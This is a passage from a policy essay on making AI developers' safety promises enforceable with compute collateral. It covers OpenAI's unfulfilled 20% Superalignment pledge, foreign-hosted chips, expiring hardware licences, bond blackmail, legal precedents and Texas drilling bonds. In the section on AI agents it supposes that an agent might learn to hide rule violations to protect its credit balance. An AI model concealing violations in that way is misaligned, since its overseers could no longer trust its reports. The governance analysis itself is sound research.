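Computing power can serve as collateral if the developer loses it for breaking a promise. A developer can place chips where another party can switch them off or seize them, or it can prepay for computing time and agree to lose the unused balance after a breach. A promise to spend a share of its compute on safety research is not collateral, because a developer that breaks it keeps the chips and can use them for something else.

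### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to 20%. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between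 reviews, managers routinely refused. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though one said the shortage had existed from the start.

Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

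OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in a public post and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They also described a shift toward more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, so whether it broke its promise is less clear than the reporting suggests. One of Kahn's sources listed several readings the team had considered possible. The table shows how much compute each reading would have required, assuming that the compute secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year and that OpenAI's total supply then doubled annually, to 800 units in the fourth year.

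| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original supply every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original supply every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| A little at first, most in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.3% |

On the last reading, a team that had received 2 units in its first year was on schedule when OpenAI closed it. The New Yorker's figure would be consistent with this if its percentages refer to the same total. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

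Kahn's several sources were anonymous, but Leike backed up part of their account under his own name. This evidence makes it very likely that the team got far less compute than most readers of the announcement would have expected. But if OpenAI had posted a bond to guarantee the promise as worded, an adjudicator in May 2024 would have had trouble finding a clear breach.

### How to make a promised share checkable

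A checkable promise needs a written list of the chips and supply contracts that make up the starting total, and a minimum for each quarter. Suppose the list comes to 100,000 chips and the developer owes the safety team 5% of their time. That is equivalent to 5,000 chips running continuously, or about 11 million chip-hours a quarter. If the team received only 1.5%, it would be short about 7.7 million chip-hours, worth about $15 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The developer could gain much more than that by diverting the time if the chips helped it launch a product sooner, so a bond set at the rental value might be too small.

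An auditor could compare the developer's job logs, which record what ran on each chip and when, with its cloud bills and electricity use. The agreement would have to specify how much an hour on an old chip counts for and how to treat idle time. Idle hours should count as missing if managers refuse the team's requests, but perhaps not if the team has no experiments to run.

Deciding which work qualifies is harder. Research that makes a model follow instructions better can improve both its safety and its sales. OpenAI said the new team's work would add to its existing efforts on current models, so an auditor would have needed to know how much compute those efforts already used. Otherwise the company could have met its target by relabelling existing work.

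Even with perfect accounts, the developer would owe the promised share whether or not it cheated on its testing, so the promise would not deter an early release.

### Chips in another country

Patell and Guest suggest a way to use compute as a deposit while its owner keeps using it. The United States would back its promise of restraint by housing many AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it had little control. American users would connect remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

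For a company, pledging chips in this way could avoid two problems with pledging cash. If a developer planned to buy $400 million of chips anyway, its only carrying cost would be the extra expense of running them abroad. If that expense were 3% of the chips' value, the developer would pay $12 million a year, half the cost of the $400 million cash deposit in the earlier example. The host could also hold the chips indefinitely. Holding a cash deposit permanently would weaken the deterrent, but a working chip keeps earning its full return until the developer breaks its promise or the chip wears out.

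*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a similar commitment device, the neutral mutually verified data centre. A third country or an international institution controls the building. The state proving its compliance and the state checking it both inspect the hardware and monitor the site. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both states agree.

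Such a centre is mainly meant to let one state check sensitive records of another's AI work without seeing them. But Harack and colleagues also consider using large neutral centres for ordinary training and use of models. A state that quit the agreement would then leave some of its compute behind. They suggest that participants could move compute into neutral territory gradually and in step. If each of two developers moved $50 million of chips every three months, neither would ever have much more at risk than the other. But they would need two years to reach $400 million each, and for most of that time the pledge would be too small to deter the $200 million shortcut from the earlier examples.

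The choice of host depends on who operates the data centre as well as where it is. The United States can claim legal authority over its companies' conduct abroad, so chips in a foreign building might still be partly within its reach. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among those with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, investment is an imperfect measure of computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects that made up 36% of the value.

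Richardson and colleagues also point out that a legal claim is weaker than physical control. The host still controls the building. But an operator that depends on the American government might hesitate to cut off an American developer. If the chips are to secure a promise by the United States, both the host and the operator should be outside US control.

### Inspecting chips and protecting models

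Someone has to confirm that the pledged chips are where the owner says they are. A host can count them and check serial numbers. A rival in a third country could send its own inspectors, or time the chips' replies to messages, which can't travel faster than light. If a trusted server sends a chip a question and gets the answer within a thousandth of a second, the chip, or at least the device that holds its secret key, must be within 150 kilometres of the server.

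The rival doesn't have to find all of the developer's other chips, which would be much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI, a research organisation, located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced about 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, though it was looking only for large facilities. A treaty that capped all computing power would need a fuller count, but a rough idea of the developer's total is enough to judge how much losing the pledged chips would hurt. Ten thousand chips are half the capacity of a developer that owns 20,000, but 1% for one that owns a million.

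The holder also needs to know that the chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their controls. In a process called attestation, a security processor signs a report on the hardware and the software running on it. The report is only as trustworthy as the processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, warn that manufacturers usually design commercial security features to resist attackers less determined than a rival state. An attacker might compromise a device in the factory, divert it to a secret site or tamper with it in a known data centre.

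If two blocs of countries distrust each other, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would work only if their outputs matched. Aarne and Petrie expect this to raise costs somewhat, and illustrate it with an increase in overhead from 5% to 10%. On $400 million of chips, that would add $20 million.

Confidentiality is probably the hardest requirement. A developer that runs a model abroad has to load the model's weights onto machines that someone else can physically reach. Confidential computing, which recent chips such as Nvidia's H100 support, hides data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. But Harack and colleagues note that a state with physical access might still get around it, and that neutral data centres face security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

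A centre used only for checking records could have no outside connection, but that defence isn't available if the developer is supposed to use the chips remotely. The developer might respond by keeping its best models at home and sending only routine work abroad, so that it would lose less if the host seized the chips.

The owner might also want a way to erase its models in an emergency. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could keep the right to wipe, or even destroy, every device in the centre that stores data. This wouldn't necessarily weaken the deterrent, because a developer that destroyed its pledged chips to stop the host from taking them would still lose them. The rival, however, would get no compensation.

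A bigger weakness is that a developer can copy a finished model. It could spend six months training one on the pledged chips, send the weights to its own computers and then break its promise, losing the chips but keeping the model. The deposit therefore works better if the developer needs the chips every day to serve customers, or if the agreement requires the models to stay in the centre.

### Licences that expire

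The developer could also keep the chips and run them under hardware licences, which are digital permissions that chips need to work at full capacity. If the developer breaks its promise, the issuer refuses to renew the licences, and the chips slow down or stop once the current ones expire. With weekly licences, this would take at most seven days.

Harack and colleagues distinguish licensing systems by who controls them. A developer that issues its own licences has pledged nothing, because it can leave the agreement and keep its chips running. If a rival issues the licences, the developer has a lot to lose, but it also has to trust the rival with its business. The parties can instead divide the power to issue licences among several key-holders.

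If five key-holders must all approve every renewal, any one of them can stop the chips, and so could an accident at one site. If each site independently has a 2% chance of being out of action on renewal day, all five would be working on only about 90% of renewal days. If approval from any three is enough, the chance of too few sites working drops below one in 10,000. But three key-holders acting together could then keep a cheating developer's chips running, so their independence matters.

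Withholding a licence is much easier to reverse than seizing or destroying a chip. Suppose an adjudicator wrongly finds against an honest developer, and an appeal restores the licences after three months. If the chips were worth $400 million and lose 30% of their value in a year, the developer loses about $34 million instead of $400 million. With the usual chances of 0.6 for a correct forfeiture and 0.05 for a false one, this would reduce the pledge needed to deter a $200 million shortcut from $364 million to about $336 million. This assumes the appeal clears every honest developer and no dishonest ones.

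A penalty that takes effect unless someone acts has some precedent. Patell and Guest cite the UN resolution that supported the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Once a participant complained of serious non-compliance, sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. An expiring licence works the same way, so a developer gains nothing by blocking a decision. But an honest developer could lose its chips for a while if the key-holders couldn't agree.

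The technology isn't ready for promises between determined rivals. Chipmakers would have to build the mechanism into new chips, and Harack and colleagues expect this to take at least a few years. Locks on whole racks of existing chips might be available sooner but easier to remove. A developer that has the hardware in its own building can also spend months trying to defeat the lock.

The developer has reason to worry too. Aarne and Petrie point out that if one bloc designed the licensing processor for the other's chips, it might leave a hidden flaw that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They think letting rivals design each other's protective casings would be safer. A team that expects its opponent to attack a casing has good reason to make it strong, and can do so without controlling the chips inside.

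### Taking the chips back by force

Unlike most borrowers, a state can send troops to recover its deposit. Patell and Guest consider this one of the main problems with escrow. If the United States were using powerful AI to overwhelm an adversary, it might use the same military capabilities to take its chips back from the host.

A proposed partial solution is for the host to destroy the chips as soon as it sees an attack on the adversary. The United States would then have to strike both countries at once, which is harder than striking one. The threat may be believable because the host would give up little by destroying chips it is about to lose anyway. But the host might fear retaliation, and a powerful state could offer to leave it alone if it handed the chips over intact.

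Destruction works only if it is quick, and a quick decision is more likely to be wrong. If the host has a 1% chance each year of destroying the chips after a false alarm, an honest owner of $400 million of chips loses $4 million a year on average. An automatic switch would leave less time for bribery or threats, but Patell and Guest warn that an adversary could forge the evidence that triggers it. In their example, the switch cuts the power to important military data centres, so a forged signal could leave a country without them in the middle of a crisis.

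Cutting the power is mechanically simple. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can shut down every chip in a facility from a single point, and they expect this to remain reliable even when more delicate controls fail. It also leaves the chips intact, so the host can reverse a mistaken shutdown. But an attacker who captures the building can turn the power back on.

A developer can't invade the country that hosts its chips, but it may be able to get a court order, hack the controls or ask its own government for help. The protection a foreign host provides therefore depends on the developer's relations with that government. If officials regard the developer as a national asset, they may treat the seizure of its chips as an attack on their country.

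### What happens as the chips lose value?

Chips lose value as they age and better ones arrive. Suppose a developer pledges $400 million of chips that lose 30% of their value each year. At first, forfeiture makes cheating cost $220 million more than honesty on average, enough to deter a shortcut worth $200 million. A year later, the chips are worth $280 million and the difference is only $154 million, too little to deter the same shortcut.

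| Years after the pledge | Value of the chips | Average extra cost of cheating | Initial pledge needed to deter a $200m shortcut at this date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400m | $220m | $364m |
| 1 | $280m | $154m | $519m |
| 2 | $196m | $108m | $742m |
| 3 | $137m | $75m | $1,060m |

The exact rate matters less because the original pledge is only 10% larger than the minimum, so any fall of more than about 9% makes it too small. At 30% a year, that happens after a little over three months. The parties would need regular valuations, and the developer would have to add chips or cash whenever the total fell below the minimum. In this example, the developer would owe at least another $84 million at the end of the first year.

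However, a chip's market price can understate its owner's loss, because replacing scarce chips takes time. Suppose the year-old chips are worth $280 million, replacing them takes four months, and each month of delay costs $30 million. The developer would lose $400 million, which brings the average extra cost of cheating back up to $220 million. If replacement took one month, the developer would lose $310 million, and the average extra cost would be about $171 million, too little to deter the shortcut.

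In these cases, chips are partly a hostage in the economist's sense. They may also remain a stronger deterrent than cash as the prize grows. If the race intensifies and a month's delay costs $60 million, a four-month delay raises the total loss to $520 million and the average extra cost to $286 million. But if the gain from the shortcut has doubled to $400 million, the extra cost is still too small to outweigh it.

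The pledge can also shrink relative to the developer's total compute. A developer that pledges 10% of its compute and then triples its total each year has only about 1% at risk two years later. OpenAI's promise had the same limitation, because it covered a share of the compute secured "to date". A pledge can avoid this by covering a fixed share of the compute the developer currently uses, though outsiders would then need to know how much that is. The agreement should also specify the generation of the chips, or a developer could pledge machines it was about to retire.

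### Chips that already secure a loan

Many AI chips are already collateral for the loans that paid for them. Suppose the developer still owes a lender $250 million on its year-old chips when the holder seizes them and sells them for $280 million. If the lender has first claim, the sale repays the debt and leaves $30 million. The developer loses $280 million of chips but no longer owes $250 million, so the forfeiture costs it $30 million. On average, cheating then costs only $16.5 million more than honesty, before counting any delay.

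If the holder destroyed the chips, the developer would still owe the $250 million and lose the chips' full value. A lender would be unlikely to agree, because it would lose its security too. If a separate subsidiary had borrowed the money without a guarantee from its parent, it could default and leave the lender with most of the loss.

A rival should therefore search the public registers for existing claims and ask the lender to agree in writing to give up its priority. The lender will probably want a higher interest rate or other security in return. This adds to the carrying cost and could cancel out the advantage of pledging chips the developer was going to buy anyway.

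### Prepaid compute and AI agents

Developers often rent compute from cloud companies, so they can pledge prepaid credits but not the chips themselves. Suppose a developer pays a cloud company $400 million for computing time over two years and agrees to forfeit the unused credits if it releases a model before an outside laboratory has tested it. If the developer does so, the cloud company already has the money and can close the account immediately.

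But the balance falls as the developer uses it. If it spends evenly, only $200 million remains after a year, and the average extra cost of cheating falls to $110 million. The agreement would need a minimum balance of $364 million that the developer could not spend until its promise ended. That part is effectively a cash deposit held by a cloud company, so the developer bears the carrying cost again. Credits in dollars buy more computing as prices fall, whereas credits for hours on a particular chip lose value as the chip does.

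A cloud company that could cancel the credits and keep the payment would gain from finding a breach. It might also lose a major customer by enforcing the agreement, which would give it a reason to overlook a breach. An independent adjudicator should decide whether a breach occurred, and the forfeited computing time could go to university researchers or a public testing laboratory.

Credits could also secure the conduct of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as buying goods or hiring other agents. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes limiting what an agent may do according to its results in robustness audits. Each contract states a penalty for breaking its rules, and the total penalties on an agent's open contracts can't exceed a ceiling set by the agent's weakest audit result. An agent with a $10,000 ceiling could take on two contracts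 with penalties of $4,000 and $6,000, but not a third until it finished one of them. An agent's permissions also shrink over time unless it passes new audits.

A ceiling on penalties doesn't ensure that anyone pays them. A compute bond could ensure payment by requiring the agent's operator to lock up $10,000 of credits before the agent accepts the contracts. A program could cancel the credits when a violation occurred, since Baxi limits the scheme to tasks whose rules a machine can check. The ceiling limits only the agreed penalties, so an agent could still do far more than $10,000 of damage.

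The deterrent should target the operator, who chooses the agent and pays for its compute. An agent might behave more carefully if running out of credits would stop it from finishing its work, but that depends on how its developer trained it. It might also learn to hide violations to protect its balance.

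## When can a bond be used for blackmail?

Anyone who can make a developer forfeit its bond has power over that developer. The holder of a $400 million bond could threaten to claim a violation that never happened unless the developer pays $37 million. An honest developer might pay, because fighting the claim could cost more.

### Williamson's hostage model

Oliver Williamson, the economist who used the "ugly princess" example, analysed both the benefits of a pledge and the danger of blackmail. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) contrasts commitments that support trade with threats made against rivals. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) gives a fuller account and models a supplier that must build specialised equipment before its buyer knows whether it will want the product.

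Suppose the equipment costs $10 million and has no other use, and making the product costs another $30 million. The product could turn out to be worth between $0 and $100 million to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 million to break even, and the buyer cancels half the time. If the buyer pledges $10 million, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels, the supplier can break even at $40 million. The buyer's average profit rises from $12.5 million to $14.5 million.

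Williamson gives three reasons why cash may not be the ideal pledge, though it looks like one in this model. The supplier might provoke a cancellation, for example by withholding information while obeying the letter of the contract. It might claim to have spent $10 million on equipment when it spent much less, then find a pretext to take the pledge. Since no contract covers everything, even a candid supplier can use the gaps to haggle.

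A rival AI developer could make a similar false claim about its investment, saying that it was holding back a model worth $400 million when the model had failed in training. Williamson thought the danger was especially great if the supplier could enter the buyer's own market, and a rival developer already competes in that market.

An "ugly princess", a pledge worth little to its holder, would give the holder little reason to seize it, but Williamson recommends one only when the pledge is meant to screen out bad risks. A supplier that needs to recover its investment wants a pledge it can use. In the example above, if the $10 million were destroyed after a cancellation, the supplier would have to charge about $45.5 million instead of $40 million.

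Instead of finding an asset the holder doesn't want, developers can make cash just as useless to the holder by agreeing that any forfeited money goes to someone else.

### When is the threat credible?

A threat is credible if the holder would gain by carrying it out. Let B be the size of the bond, a the share the holder keeps after a forfeiture, q the chance that a false claim succeeds, and c what the claim costs the holder. A false claim is profitable when

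aqB > c.

Suppose a holder would keep the whole $400 million bond if a false claim succeeded, the claim has a 10% chance of success, and making it costs $5 million. The holder would gain $35 million on average, after subtracting the $5 million cost from an expected $40 million. The developer would lose $40 million on average, plus perhaps $5 million in legal fees. Any payment between $35 million and $45 million therefore leaves both better off, on average, than fighting over the claim. To be paid, the holder must also make a credible commitment not to repeat the demand later.

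If the holder doesn't receive the forfeited money, making the same false claim costs the holder $5 million. The developer can then refuse to pay, and the holder does better not to make the claim.

The threat can still work if the holder has committed itself to carrying it out. If it holds bonds from ten developers, spending $5 million to punish one that refuses might frighten the other nine into paying. A rival may also gain from the forfeiture without receiving any of the money, because it weakens a competitor. If the developer's loss is worth $100 million to the rival, a false claim with a 10% chance of success costs $5 million and has an average benefit of $10 million.

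Leskelä argues in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that it should usually be harder to prove a commitment to extortion than one to cooperation. The essay is about bargaining between advanced AI systems, but the reasoning is general. Proving one's intentions often takes effort from both sides. Trading partners make that effort because they both want the deal, but the target of a threat has little reason to help prove it is real. A kidnapper, for example, could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that obliges him to kill his hostages if nobody pays.

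Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which are well suited to destructive threats but may not be able to represent a complicated voluntary agreement.

Some safety bonds would come close to this exception. Suppose a program forfeits the bond unless the holder approves its renewal every week. The developer checked the program before posting the bond, so the holder doesn't need to prove that its threat would work. It can carry out the threat by withholding approval, and it loses almost nothing by doing so. Automatic forfeiture stops a developer from keeping its money by blocking a decision, but it also makes blackmail easier. If any three of five key-holders can approve the renewal, a blackmailer needs at least three of them to refuse.

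### A holder with nothing to gain is cheap to bribe

Sending the money elsewhere makes false claims less attractive, but it also gives the holder less reason to make a true one. Suppose the developer takes a shortcut worth $200 million, and a claim against it would succeed 60% of the time. If the holder claims, the developer expects to lose $240 million. A holder that keeps the bond expects to gain $235 million from claiming, after $5 million in costs, so it will want at least that much to stay silent, which is more than the shortcut is worth to the developer.

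A holder that receives nothing saves $5 million by staying silent, so even a small bribe may persuade it. If the developer pays the holder $10 million, the developer makes a $190 million profit from the shortcut.

| Share of the bond the holder keeps | Value to the holder of a false claim | Smallest bribe that would suppress a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$5m | Almost nothing |
| 10% | −$1m | $19m |
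| 50% | $15m | $115m |
| 100% | $35m | $235m |

No share of the bond deters both false claims and bribery here. The holder has to keep less than 12.5% for a false claim to lose money, but more than about 85% for bribing it to cost more than the developer's $200 million gain. Better evidence would help more than adjusting the share. If false claims succeeded only 1% of the time, they would lose money even for a holder that kept the whole bond, which would also make it expensive to bribe.

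Public law enforcement involves the same trade-off. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, find that rewarding officials for reporting violations reduces bribery but encourages them to frame innocent people. They recommend the highest possible penalties for bribery and framing but none for extortion, partly because an innocent person who paid an extortionist would also risk a fine for paying. By the same logic, a bond agreement should let a developer report blackmail without penalty, even if it has already paid the blackmailer.

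### A government with an unrelated demand

Suppose a government holds the $400 million bond and wants the developer to give its intelligence service special access to a model. An official hints that the next inspection will go badly if the company refuses. This threat would be particularly dangerous if the government also influenced the courts. If the treasury kept the money, a false claim that cost $5 million to bring and had a 50% chance of success would be worth $195 million on average. Even if the money went elsewhere, the government might bring the claim to make its next threat more believable.

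In a documented case from the 1970s, a Libyan state body claimed £50,203 under a guarantee covering an English supplier that had apparently done nothing wrong. The case resembles blackmail in that respect, but as far as the record shows, the state body wanted the money, not some other concession.

The government could promise not to abuse the bond, but holding the money would strengthen its position. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* explains how a similar problem can lead to war. Suppose a weakening state could secure 60 units of benefit by fighting this year but only 20 by fighting next year. Ignoring any discount for delay, its opponent has to offer at least 40 now to prevent a war, because the state can't trust a promise of more than 20 next year. If the opponent can offer only 30 now, the state fights, even though both sides would prefer a binding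 agreement.

A developer that expects mistreatment can refuse to post the bond. In the earlier two-developer race, bonding raised each developer's earnings from $20 million to $80 million, before carrying costs. A developer that expected to pay more than $60 million in extortion would be better off without the bond.

### A rival that engineers a trigger

A rival might also own the cloud service that the developer rents. If the developer has promised to finish its safeguards by 1 June, the rival could cut the developer's computing power in May and then claim the bond.

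Something close to this happened in construction in March 1985, when a contractor on a Libyan government project demanded payment under performance bonds totalling $1.13 million, according to the ICC's *Turkiye Is Bankasi AS v Bank of China* (1998). The subcontractor had provided workers but couldn't perform because the contractor had not advanced the necessary funds. The contractor may not have planned this, since it withheld the funds partly because the bonds meant to secure them could not be issued, but it still claimed money for a failure it had contributed to.

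Parisi describes a similar temptation in employment. An employer may promise a large severance payment to persuade someone to learn skills useful only at that company. If the payment is too attractive, the employee may find a way to get dismissed and collect it.

The bond agreement can bar a claim by anyone who helped cause the breach. The developer would still have to prove the claimant's role, and Williamson notes that induced breaches are expensive to detect or prove. An obvious step is to make sure the beneficiary doesn't control anything the developer needs in order to keep its promise.

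### An insider or an intruder

An engineer who can publish a model could threaten to release it before the tests finish unless the company pays her. An intruder who has stolen the model could make the same threat anonymously. Both cases are hypothetical. Neither person would receive any of the bond, but the bond increases what they can demand, because a leak that would otherwise cost the developer $10 million could cost $410 million if the developer also loses a $400 million bond.

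The agreement could limit forfeiture to releases that the developer's managers approved, but a dishonest developer might then stage a leak. One compromise is for the developer to forfeit a small part of the bond after any leak, and the rest only if the adjudicator finds that it arranged the leak or seriously neglected security.

A threat to report a real violation is different, because the bond is more effective if people report violations. But an employee might sell her silence instead. Suppose the agreement pays 10% of a forfeited $400 million bond to whoever first provides the evidence. If an employee has a 60% chance of success, her expected reward for reporting is $24 million, so she will want at least that much to stay quiet. If nine people know about the violation, and each could be the first to report it, the developer has to pay them at least $216 million in total, which is more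 than its $200 million gain. People who helped cause the violation should get no reward, and the adjudicator should require evidence that an employee could not easily fabricate.

### Equipment that has no other use

Some blackmail doesn't involve the bond. Suppose a developer spends $40 million installing monitoring equipment in a host's building, could resell it for only $5 million, and would have to buy new equipment if it moved to another host. The host can then raise its fees by nearly $35 million before the developer would rather leave. Economists call this hold-up, and it is a standard idea in contract theory.

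Owning equipment that can be moved can reduce the danger. In Williamson's model, a buyer whose product needs special dies, the tools that shape metal parts, can own them and lend them to the cheapest supplier. If that supplier tries to exploit the buyer, the buyer takes the dies to another. A developer could likewise own its monitoring equipment and choose a design that works in several buildings. Equipment built into the walls can't be moved, so the parties should fix the fees before the developer installs it.

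### How courts treat unfair calls

The law gives a developer little protection if its bank has promised to pay on demand. The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Edward Owen Engineering Ltd v Barclays Bank International Ltd* (1978), which arose from the Libyan claim.

In November 1976 Edward Owen agreed to build glasshouses covering about five acres in Libya for £502,030. The customer required a guarantee for 10% of the price. Barclays gave it to a Libyan state bank, promising to pay "on demand without proof or conditions", and Edward Owen promised to reimburse Barclays. The customer was supposed to provide a confirmed letter of credit for the price, but the one it sent allowed payment only with the customer's authorisation. Edward Owen tried to have it corrected, then abandoned the contract, and the customer claimed the full guarantee.

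The Court of Appeal refused to stop Barclays from paying. Lord Denning held that a bank must honour such a guarantee unless it has notice of clear fraud, whether or not the supplier has broken the contract. Lord Justice Browne was prepared to assume that the customer had failed to provide the promised letter of credit, but said this fell far short of establishing fraud. The customer might have had a genuine argument about what the contract required.

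The court was mainly concerned that international trade relies on banks keeping these promises without investigating every dispute. Edward Owen could try to recover the money from the customer, but their contract required disputes to go to the Libyan courts, and Edward Owen said it would be practically impossible to get a visa to sue there. The court was willing to consider letting the company sue the customer in England.

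The fraud exception comes from cases such as a New York decision of 1941, in which the court had to assume that a seller had intentionally failed to ship any of the goods. Later English decisions have kept it narrow. In a case summarised by the ICC, the party resisting payment argued that a claim was abusive because the contractor had already done the work, but it lost at trial and on appeal. Mondaq's *Standby letters of credit autonomy principle still stands* describes another case, in which the beneficiary had certified that money was "due and owing". The High Court held that the beneficiary's honest belief mattered, not whether a tribunal had already ruled that the money was owed.

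A bank has a better chance of resisting payment if the guarantee itself was obtained by fraud. The bank argued this in *Solo Industries UK Ltd v Canara Bank* (2001), and the court refused to order payment without a full trial.

A vague trigger in a safety bond makes this worse. A rival that honestly believes a software update was a "new model" can demand the money without committing fraud, even if it is wrong. A blackmailer who knows that the developer kept its promise would be committing fraud, and a written offer to drop the claim for $37 million could help prove it, but the developer would need that proof before the bank paid.

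The developer can sue afterwards, but blackmail still becomes more profitable. Suppose a holder can collect $400 million on a false demand and has a 40% chance of keeping it after a lawsuit. If the demand costs $5 million to make, its expected value is $155 million, compared with $35 million when a false claim had only a 10% chance of success.

Lord Denning thought that a wise supplier would treat the guarantee as a possible discount and set its price to allow for this risk. A supplier can manage that when the guarantee is worth 10% of the contract. But a developer posting $400 million has no price to raise, so it should refuse terms that let a rival collect simply by demanding payment.

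### Which remedies work?

A neutral holder, such as a bank that releases the money only after a ruling, can't keep the bond for itself. Bribing the bank doesn't help the developer much, because the bank doesn't decide whether a violation occurred. The bank's government could still order it to freeze or hand over the money, so the bank should be outside the reach of any government that might want to use the bond as leverage. Pledging chips abroad requires the same care in choosing a host.

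Separate adjudicators are probably more important, because they can reduce the chance that a false claim succeeds. They should receive the same fee whatever they decide. The agreement can also let the rival, the testing laboratory and a regulator each bring a claim, so that a developer can't hide a violation by bribing just one of them. Adding claimants doesn't make blackmail more profitable if none of them gains from the forfeiture. The developer could still try to bribe the adjudicators, which is another reason to have several.

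Paying forfeited money to a third party removes the claimant's direct profit. But a rival would still have an interest in hurting a competitor, and a rival that had relied on a broken promise would get no compensation. A recipient that depended on forfeited bonds, such as a research institute, would also have reason to press for more findings of breach, although it would have little influence if it couldn't bring claims or choose adjudicators.

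The claimant can also post a bond, which it loses if its claim fails. Suppose the claimant has to put up $40 million and would keep the developer's $400 million if its claim succeeds. A false claim, which fails 90% of the time, now loses $1 million on average instead of earning $35 million. A true claim, which fails 40% of the time, is still worth $219 million on average, so the developer would have to pay more than its $200 million gain to bribe the claimant into dropping it.

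This is the only remedy here that deals with both blackmail and bribery while leaving the adjudicator's accuracy unchanged. But it works only if a true claim is much more likely to succeed than a false one. A small laboratory or a whistleblower might not have $40 million, and governments may refuse to put their own money at risk.

Reciprocal pledges make each side vulnerable to the other. In Williamson's version, two companies buy specialised goods from each other, and each keeps the equipment it built for the other's orders, so neither holds an asset of the other's that it could seize. Suppose two developers test each other's models, and each set of tests costs $30 million and sells for $40 million. If the tests are worth only $35 million to one developer this year, it could save $5 million by cancelling. But it would also lose the $10 million profit from testing the other's models, so it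 continues.

Williamson limits this argument to cases in which both sides put specialised assets at risk. Competition authorities may also object, and he quotes American merger guidelines from 1968 that called reciprocal buying "an economically unjustified business practice". If two developers instead hold each other's cash bonds, the threat of retaliation discourages each from making false claims. It also discourages them from making claims about real violations, so someone else needs the right to bring a claim.

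Small staged deposits, which the developer gets back after each round of tests, limit what a blackmailer can demand. If a false claim costs $5 million to make and has a 10% chance of success, it makes no profit on average when the deposit is $50 million or less. But with the usual error rates, a $50 million deposit deters only shortcuts worth up to $27.5 million. That might be enough for a minor round of tests, but deterring the $200 million shortcut in the earlier examples would take a bond more than seven times as large.

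## Have bonds changed behaviour in other industries and in experiments?

The clearest evidence that bonds change behaviour comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. A company must plug a well when it stops producing, because an open well can contaminate groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, so a company with few assets may prefer to go out of business and leave the job to the state. A 2001 Texas law required every producer to post a bond to guard against this.

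Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by using its gradual introduction in Texas. From March 2002, each producer had to post its bond when its annual operating licence next came up for renewal. The renewal month depended on when the company had first applied for a licence, so similar companies could face the requirement many months apart. Boomhower could compare companies that already had bonds with others that didn't yet need them, while both faced the same oil price. Companies with different renewal months did not differ significantly in output or number of leases, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

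An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), estimates that the rule pushed about 6% of producers out of the market immediately. Those that left were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. The next table shows the share of companies already producing before 1997 that left in each year, measured from March to February.

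| Size of company | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Fewer companies than usual left in the following year, so some of those that went in 2002 would probably have gone soon anyway.

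Among the smallest 80% of companies, those that stayed in business cut their oil and gas output by 4% to 5% when they became bonded. Output hardly changed at licence renewal in earlier and later years, which suggests that the bond caused the cut. The largest 20%, which produce most of the oil and gas, did not change their output. Much of the production that the small companies gave up continued under larger companies with better environmental records. The small companies transferred leases to them, often in the two months before their own bond fell due.

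The environmental results were larger. Before the rule, companies going out of business left about 16 unplugged wells a month in total, and afterwards they left about 3. Violations of state rules fell by about 23% per lease, and well blowouts became less common. These are mainly comparisons of the years before and after the rule, so they are less secure than the comparison by renewal month. But a chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, which makes an industry-wide cause less likely.

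### Why the Texas rule worked

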